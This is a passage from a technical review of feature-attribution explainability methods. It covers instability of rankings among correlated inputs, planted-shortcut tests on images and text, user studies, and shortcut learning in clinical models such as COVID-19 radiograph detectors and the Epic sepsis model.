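The theorem assumes that for some pair of inputs $j$ and $k$, $j$ scores higher than $k$ in one near-optimal model and lower in another. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ are an example when the inputs are copies. For the proof, a complete ranking must place one input above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ is also above $k$ for the second model. But $k$ scores higher in that model, so a faithful ranking must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

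The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and it assumes only that the two models exist. It shows less of a three-way trade-off than the paper suggests, because faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. By the definition above, a ranking faithful to both models would have to put $j$ above $k$ and $k$ above $j$. Allowing ties helps only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may leave a pair undecided but must never reverse a model's order.

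The assumption is therefore what matters in practice. It holds if swapping $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, the class contains a mirror image of every model (the same model with $j$ and $k$ swapped), and some near-optimal model scores the two inputs differently. That model's mirror image is then equally accurate and has the opposite ranking. Correlation alone isn't enough for the assumption to hold. In a set of 32,581 real loans, no correlated pair was unstable, including the borrower's age and length of credit history, which had a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history, too large a difference for retraining to reverse.

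### Bounds that depend on modelling assumptions

The paper also derives how much more importance the favoured input gets than each of its correlated companions. For gradient boosting, the ratio is $1/(1 - \rho^2)$. This result depends on further axioms, which state that importance is proportional to the number of splits on an input, and that in a model with $T$ trees the first input chosen gets $T/(2 - \rho^2)$ splits while each companion gets $1 - \rho^2$ times as many. The Lean proof shows that the ratio follows from these axioms, but it can't show that boosted trees satisfy them.

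The paper's own measurements show that they don't when the correlation is high. The table compares the predicted ratio of split counts with the ratio in XGBoost models of different depths.

| Correlation | Predicted | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

These experiments used groups of five inputs. When each tree has only one split, the counts assumed for a group that large add up to more splits than there are trees. The researchers fit a correction for shallow trees and describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

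For lasso, the paper gives a ratio of infinity at any positive correlation, on the grounds that lasso selects exactly one input from each correlated group. A simple case contradicts this. Let $y = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation $\rho$ is positive but below 1. The squared error is then strictly convex, so lasso has a unique solution, and by symmetry the two weights must be equal. Setting the derivative to zero gives

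$$w_1 = w_2 = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2(1 + \rho)}$$

for any penalty strength $\lambda$ below $2(1 + \rho)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.9, both weights are 0.974 and the ratio is 1. Lasso does tend to pick one input when several are nearly noiseless measurements of a single signal, but a correlation by itself does not imply this.

The core theorem can still apply to this example, because in finite samples the two weights differ slightly and which one is larger varies from sample to sample. No fixed ranking then agrees with every fitted model. But the scores hardly change when the order reverses. The weights might be 0.97 and 0.98, and few users would care which input had the larger one.

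### How common unstable rankings are

To measure how often this problem arises, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ordered the two inputs differently from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

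This is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of inputs anywhere in the ranking, even if both were near the bottom. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes it as the share in which the most important input changes. Datasets with more inputs have many more pairs, which probably explains some of the difference between small and large datasets.

The researchers consider 68% a conservative figure, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is just above 10%. But using only 20 models can also lead to false positives, since a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. With 20 independent pairs of this kind, the chance that at least one appears unstable is 79%. The survey is good evidence that many datasets contain some pair of correlated inputs whose order depends on the seed, but it doesn't show how often this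 affects the inputs that users care about.

### A changed ranking or a changed model

A feature ranking that changes between training runs can still be correct for each model. If one run produces $f = x_1$ and the next produces $f = x_2$, a method that describes the fitted model should rank the inputs differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* accepts this and distinguishes explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns. But it also calls an audit for proxy discrimination a coin flip when a protected attribute's proxy is correlated with another input of similar importance. That is misleading for an auditor who examines the model a bank uses. Two auditors who train their own models with different seeds are examining different models, and one model may rely more on the proxy than the other does. Auditors should repeat the audit whenever the bank retrains its model.

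This defence does not cover explainer noise, since the model stays the same while the ranking changes. It also does not cover scores that change because two models extrapolate differently to impossible inputs. An analyst can check whether a changed score reflects changed reliance by giving both models realistic examples in which the correlated inputs disagree and comparing their outputs.

Marginal Shapley values are linear in the model, so averaging the signed values of several models gives exactly the values of a model that averages their predictions, rather than those of any individual model. For $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$, the result describes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. If a lender makes its decisions with that averaged model, the averaged attribution is faithful to it. DASH has this property as the first paper defines it, but the theorem paper averages absolute values, which in general don't equal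 the averaged model's values. For the models $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $-2x_1 + 3x_2$, at the point (1, 1), the signed averages are 0.5 and 0.5, while the absolute averages are 2.5 and 2.5.

Averages also suit a biologist who wants to know which genes carry information about a disease and isn't interested in any single model. But averages can still assign importance to an input that has no effect on the label. In a simulation where the label depended on only one of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, DASH assigned the other input 8.9% of the total importance, compared with 6.8% for the best tuned model.

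An attribution averaged over retrained models can be seriously wrong for someone affected by the one that is deployed. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests that a lender could tell a rejected applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main risk factors. If the lender's model responds only to income, paying off debts would not help the applicant. Similarly, if nine of ten retrained radiograph models use the joint and the tenth, which the hospital has deployed, uses the tag, the average gives the tag a tenth of the credit even though the deployed model depends on it entirely.

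Agreement among retrained models can also be misleading, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. For example, the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained on coloured shapes consistently relied on colour. A stable ranking with colour at the top would have described those networks accurately, but it would not have shown whether colour was a core input or a spurious one.

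## Planted shortcuts and user studies

Researchers can test whether attribution methods reveal shortcuts by planting one themselves. They add an artefact, such as a tag, to the training images of one class and train a model. Then they edit new images to confirm that the model relies on the artefact, and check whether the attribution scores show this. They can also run the same check on a model trained without the artefact to find false alarms. Researchers usually make the artefact easy to learn, because they are testing the attribution method, not which of two equally predictive cues a model prefers.

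### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used hand radiographs from five age groups, knee radiographs with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three artefacts: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand radiographs, the artefact marked children who had not reached puberty. They classed models with a spurious score above 0.85 as dependent on the artefact, and models with scores below 0.1 for all three artefacts as normal.

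They tested the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy versions of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals while passing the gradient back through the network. They compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

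The table gives their results for the hand radiographs. The "ideal map" marks the artefact and nothing else.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in image: dependent model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag in image: normal model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag in image: dependent and normal models | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
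| No tag in image: dependent and normal models | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur in image: dependent model and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first row simulates an engineer who already suspects the tag and looks at tagged images. All four methods highlight the tag, but the second row shows that they also highlight it when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the dependent model's (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on it.

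The fourth row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this situation. The numbers support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change. For the other methods, the two models' maps differ quite a lot, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But the maps of two normal models with different starting weights might differ just as much, and without that comparison the values are hard to interpret.

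None of the methods marked the blurred background clearly. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because an appendix table lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. But an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, also found attribution methods ineffective for artefacts that are hard to see.

### Known and unknown artefacts

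Suppose a model's output is the state of the joint plus twice the tag, where the tag is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the tag a score of 2 on a tagged film and 0 on an untagged one. A model that ignores tags would also give the tag a score of 0. An engineer who suspects the tag can pick a tagged film, ask for an explanation of the class that the tag predicts, and look at the corner where the tag appears, but someone who doesn't suspect it has no reason to make those choices.

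Another problem is that blur occupies the same pixels as the background. A map that highlights the background would not show whether the model responds to its blur, its colour or the objects in it.

Adebayo and colleagues found that two other kinds of explanation also depend on a user already suspecting the shortcut. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, using example images that somebody has collected. When the researchers tested for each artefact, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than attribution maps, but its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, did not reveal any of the artefacts. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. If the model relied on tags, more of the top-ranked training images for a tagged test image had tags, but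 an engineer would have to choose a tagged test image and notice the pattern.

A newer method partly removes the need to choose the right test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model had learned to associate a red patch with sheep and often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep in one such image, which did not explain the mistake. The new method found the most influential training image and identified the patch as the region that mattered. An engineer could therefore start from an unexplained error without already suspecting a patch. However, the published example uses a single conspicuous patch, and blur would be as hard to recognise in a training image as in a test image.

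### What people conclude from explanations

Similarity between maps is only a stand-in for what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess models that classify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned all participants either to learn about possible spurious signals or not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

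| Median rating | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Dependent model, not told | Dependent model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about spurious signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the dependent model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method works for people who don't know what to look for. That is right if success means rejecting the model, but the explanations did affect ratings. Among participants who had not been warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered the dependent model's median rating from 4 to 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the normal model at 4. Influential images lowered it to 3 as well, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. These medians are coarse, and participants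 who knew about spurious signals but saw only predictions rated the dependent model higher than the normal one.

The study can't fully separate people's failings from the methods'. Participants judged whether to deploy a model, so someone could notice a tag and still consider the model good enough. SmoothGrad's maps were probably part of the problem. On tagged dog photographs, their similarity to the ideal map was 0.76 for a dependent model and 0.73 for a normal one, so even a well-informed participant would have had little basis for telling the two apart.

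In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) simulated both the AI and its explanations to remove the methods' failings. The supposed AI judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each judgement, it displayed five other images that it treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this meant that the AI had used the irrelevant background. An instruction video warned the 59 participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

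Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 60.1 when the person in the images was as far from the tracks as in the original, and 48.5 when the distance varied. For the background, the averages were 55.0 and 53.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forty participants showed no clear preference, 14 preferred matching backgrounds, and five preferred varied ones. Accurate explanations and a general warning therefore did not lead most people to penalise reliance on an irrelevant input. But the researchers asked how well the AI had done its job, not what it had relied on, so some participants may have noticed the background and considered it harmless.

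People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In a small study reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of an input's attribution as evidence of which way to change that input. This can fail because, by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, an attribution score can be the same whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Seven participants misread counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would reverse a decision. They assumed that the inputs in this change were the most important ones for the original prediction.

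*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 people, including one with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Participants studied examples of a model's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Their predictions were worse with explanations that carried no information about the model than with no explanation.

Results for people who know about shortcuts may not apply to people who don't. The instructions in the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe a wolf classifier that relies on snow, then ask participants to mark irrelevant concepts, some of which the researchers had added. The task resembles the work of an engineer already searching for a shortcut.

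### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human viewer with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 140 of these models, and tested it on explanations from the other 60. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

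The idea comes from information theory. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Real classifiers do not reach the lowest possible loss, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

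Researchers planted a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image in two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. With integrated gradients, accuracy on the flat shapes was 80% for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98.7% for all three. It was still at least 98% on three-dimensional shapes that had no artefact and did not belong to the artefact's class, although people could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those heatmaps.

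Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. In a test with artificial heatmaps, the measure for known artefacts was 1.000 for ideal maps and 0.965 for maps of pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found values close to zero for pairs of random images, so the index probably depends heavily on how researchers scale the maps. This makes the rank order of the methods in the earlier study more trustworthy than the exact values.

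The classifier learned from 70 models known to depend on the same artefact and 70 known to be normal, so in that sense the artefact was not unknown. An engineer with a single suspicious model has no such examples. A more convincing test would be to train the classifier on models with a planted square and try it on models with a stripe. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of training on altered data, such as weaker use of shape, rather than reliance on the artefact.

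The two studies are compatible. An attribution map can contain information about a shortcut that is not in the image, but a person looking at the map of one model cannot extract it. The classifier had a large set of maps from comparable models with known behaviour, which the participants lacked. The evidence therefore supports comparing a model with such reference models, where they exist, but not judging a model free of shortcuts because its heatmaps look sensible.

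### What makes an artefact light up

A conspicuous artefact can cause a false alarm. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three versions of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They measured how much attribution the watermarked area received per pixel, relative to the whole image, on test images with and without the watermark.

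The ratio was about 2 when the test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever version the model had been trained on. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio. Whether the watermark had predicted the class during training or had been evenly distributed explained only 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from models trained on images without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, produced similar maps.

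In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network layer by layer, highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class. Clark and colleagues cast doubt on this well-known success when they tested two variants of the method, with the same settings, and found that both also highlighted watermarks that had no relation to the class.

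Their most striking result came when they reversed the colour code, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same, and the networks classified them equally well. But two of the five methods gave the watermarked area less attribution than usual in all three versions, and integrated gradients did so in two. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so if the baseline is zero, a bright pixel gets a large multiplier under the original code and a small one under the reversed code.

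Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution mostly reflects the test image and not what the model has learned. This conclusion is slightly too strong. They took absolute values, which discards the direction of the effect, although one would expect this shortcut to push the output consistently towards "dog". An input can also affect a model's output without having predicted the label in training. The models trained without watermarks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, so the watermark did change their outputs, and some attribution to it was correct. The study is strong evidence against inferring a learned shortcut from a highlighted watermark. It is weaker evidence that the scores misstate how much the models relied on the watermark, because Clark and colleagues did not measure how much each model's output changed when they added it.

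*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a test in which coughs served as a shortcut for recognising emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. They also assigned some importance to coughs for a model trained on the original recordings. The researchers consider this reasonable, since coughs may well affect the output of a model trained on few of them.

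*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) links such an artefact to the label only in the test data. In the text version, after training, the researchers insert a meaningless word such as "peach" into 95% of the test sentences with a positive label. An explanation that credits the word because it is correlated with the label would be wrong, since the model could not have learned that link. As with the coughs, though, an unfamiliar word can still change the output.

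### Planted words

In text, researchers can plant a word and check whether an attribution method gives it the highest score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, one word determined the label; in the others, the label depended on a word that counted only when another was present, or on the order of two words. They trained BERT, a pretrained transformer, and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Both correctly classified at least 99.7% of new examples containing the shortcut, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance on these examples.

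The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, as a range over the datasets. The results for integrated gradients and LIME use one of the better settings.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
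| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

No method was best for both networks, and small details also mattered. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. Treating this list as a vector and taking its length worked almost perfectly for BERT, but taking the mean of its numbers lowered the share to between 0.34 and 0.46. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between methods may be unreliable. Even so, an engineer who plans to use a method on a particular network could first plant a shortcut in it and see which settings work.

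Looking at many explanations together can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) describes grouping all the examples in a dataset by which words had high scores. The scores were gradient lengths, which work well for BERT. One group contained all 227 examples with a planted two-word shortcut and no others. This method works only if the dataset contains examples of the shortcut and the scores are good enough to pick it out.

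In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a subtler shortcut in GPT-2, a small language model. One actor's name appeared only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names were in about 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% if the name from the negative reviews replaced the original one. When they were in 1%, the model misclassified every review in which the name didn't match the sentiment. A much rarer name that matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

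By swapping internal activations between reviews, they traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another. These heads pushed the model towards a label as soon as they picked up the name. Their method, head-based token attribution, scores each word by

$$\sum_{h} A_h \cdot D_h,$$

where $A_h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the word, and $D_h$ is how far the information it would copy from there favours one label over the other. The sum covers only heads with a large effect on the label.

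This method and LIME separated the planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. This method left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which helps when nobody knows where to set the threshold. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 to 6 percentage points. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying this shortcut in this model, so the comparison favours it. They also warn that if a model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, the method would give the full stop a high score.

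### Proposing and testing candidates

If explanations work best for known shortcuts, another approach is to generate candidate shortcuts automatically and test each one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The method keeps the patterns that pass statistical tests for predicting a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

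On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task that Sagawa and colleagues also used, this procedure confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. The confirmed patterns included the known link between negation and contradiction. Examining the data alone would not show the difference between the two models. For sentiment, the procedure found patterns that predicted the label but none that the model relied on.

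The method can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can write as code. It also has difficulty separating correlated patterns. When a text contains several candidates, the method removes them together by default and credits the resulting change to each one whose removal the code confirms. A pattern that the model being tested does not use could therefore pass because it often occurs with one that the model does use. For one dataset, Ravuru and Srivastava added a stricter version that removes a single pattern and keeps the others.

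Edited images can also help reveal shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses programs that alter an image until the model's decision changes. If the program changes only a watermark, that suggests the model uses the watermark as a shortcut. The change has to be something a person can recognise, ideally one thing at a time, because faint noise can also change a network's decision without revealing anything about the concepts it uses.

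### Weak, diffuse and redundant shortcuts

Most planted artefacts predict the label perfectly, sit in one place and have no substitutes. Natural spurious inputs may be weak, spread over the whole image and correlated with one another. For example, a hospital's films could differ in tags, borders and contrast at once. Adebayo and colleagues also set aside models with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, the range where a model that relies partly on a weak shortcut would fall. Success with a planted tag is therefore more a minimum requirement than proof that a method will work in practice.

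Redundant artefacts can mislead even the editing test that establishes the right answer. Suppose a model diagnoses arthritis when its score is above zero, and that on a healthy film the score is

$$-1.5 + \text{tag} + \text{border},$$

where each artefact is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Adding either artefact alone raises the score to −0.5 and changes no diagnosis, so each has a spurious score of 0. Adding both raises it to 0.5 and changes every diagnosis. If the score is instead $-0.5 + \max(\text{tag}, \text{border})$, adding either one is enough, but removing one from a film that has both changes nothing. An engineer who suspects several related artefacts should therefore add and remove them both separately and together.

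## Observations of clinical and deployed models

Researchers do not plant the shortcuts in real radiographs and patient records, so they have no known answer to check an attribution score against. They usually suspect a shortcut for another reason, such as a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, and then look for the input responsible. They mostly measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

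### Hospitals and scanners in radiographs

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest radiographs from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the radiographs had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. On new radiographs from these two systems, the network's AUC was 0.931, while ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network's AUC fell to 0.815 on radiographs from Indiana.

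The drop in Indiana is weaker evidence than it seems. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it was trained on. The combined figure was high because most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient came from different hospitals. Zech and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment that kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

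| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital a film came from predicted pneumonia, the network did better on films from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on films from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia.

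Attribution contributed little to this case. The published heatmaps are for a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital and which did so almost perfectly. They show what the pneumonia network could have used, but not whether it did. The heatmaps highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film. But in a sample of NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have stopped a network from identifying the hospital.

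The evidence for hip fractures comes from matching patients. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89. Other networks could recognise many of these variables from the X-ray, and identified the scanner model perfectly.

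Badgeley and colleagues then built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were matched on other variables. Matching for age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Matching for pain, recent falls and body mass index as well lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing. This tests conflicting cues without editing images, but it can't show which variable mattered most or where in the film the network found it. A fracture detector by Gale and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, which suggests that matching doesn't make every model fail, although its test patients were matched on fewer variables.

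### COVID-19 radiographs

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee made more use of attribution in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They trained networks the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive films came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from NIH, so anything that revealed the source also revealed the label. On films from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Performance also fell with simpler models, and when patients counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

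To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. These networks changed the side markers and the borders as well as the lungs.

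Editing the films confirmed that side markers and shoulder position can affect the model's output. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative film lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive film and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that the markers can have a large effect but not how often they determine a diagnosis.

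DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both of their datasets, so a network that used them could keep some of its accuracy on the new X-rays.

Removing the visible artefacts may still leave shortcuts in the images. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks still detected the data source after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs and excluded several known differences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative films in COVIDx, a public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness, like the blurred backgrounds in planted-shortcut studies, has no specific location that a heatmap could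 mark.

### Models trained without labels

Many medical classifiers are built on a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features without labels for the task. A shortcut in those features can pass into every classifier built on the model. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 classifier based on PubMedCLIP, which was trained on radiology images and their captions. The classifier's overall accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every NIH film correctly but misclassified as positive 10 of the 25 negative films (40%) from the other, more varied source.

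Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an attribution method that shows which pairs of regions lead a network to represent two images as similar. For pairs of positive films, it highlighted written annotations. The method needed neither the labels nor the source of the films, so it could have been enough to reveal the problem, provided that someone looked at the maps and recognised the text as irrelevant.

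An experiment on CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives, confirmed the reliance on text more directly. Adding a logo to every picture of a truck lowered a classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored accuracy on those pictures to 85.0%.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a model that inspects factory products by comparing photographs of them with photographs of flawless items. Attribution showed that the model relied partly on very fine pixel detail across the whole image. When they simulated an upgrade to smoother image resizing, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the model's input restored most of its performance without requiring new labels.

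Pathology models have similar weaknesses. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 such models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several organised the images more by centre than by biology. According to the review, this alone does not prove that a diagnosis relies on the centre.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other documented shortcuts, including surgical pen marks on skin and chest drains in radiographs. Unlike a hospital tag, a chest drain treats the condition the model is supposed to detect, so the two may be correlated at every hospital. But as Zech and colleagues point out, a model that relies on drains could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

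### Proxies for the label in patient records

Patient records contain many inputs like the chest drain. Doctors order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model can use the order as a sign of their suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that an input contains information about the outcome that would not be available, or not be useful, when the model has to predict it.

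Many US hospitals use the Epic sepsis model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a penalised logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics. An early evaluation found that its score often crossed the alert threshold only after doctors had given antibiotics or measured blood lactate, which they do when they suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later tested the model on data from 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for it.

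Some of the last drop occurs because sepsis is harder to predict early. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that had no access to doctors' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so reliance on doctors' behaviour may explain only the remaining 0.06. Either way, the Epic model gave doctors no useful warning before they acted. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other research had linked the model to 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis.

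Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider a before-and-after study with that result to be at high risk of bias. They tested the second version of the model, which hospitals train on their own records, and report no significant loss of performance before treatment. Their evidence is weak because the definition of sepsis used to train the model has sepsis beginning with a blood culture or antibiotics, so excluding predictions made after those orders would change little. Excluding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. However, a measure of precision also rose, which suggests that the filter changed the mix of patients too, so the lower AUC doesn't prove leakage either.

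Attribution can be more useful for tables than for images, because the columns have names and a clinician knows when staff fill them in. An input that leaks the label usually predicts it very well, so a model is likely to rely on that input and attribution is likely to score it highly. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by predicting deaths in hospital from billing codes alone, which hospitals finalise only after discharge. Three models reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98. The most important codes included cardiac arrest, brain death, palliative care and "do not resuscitate", which are recognisable as leaks without data from a second hospital.

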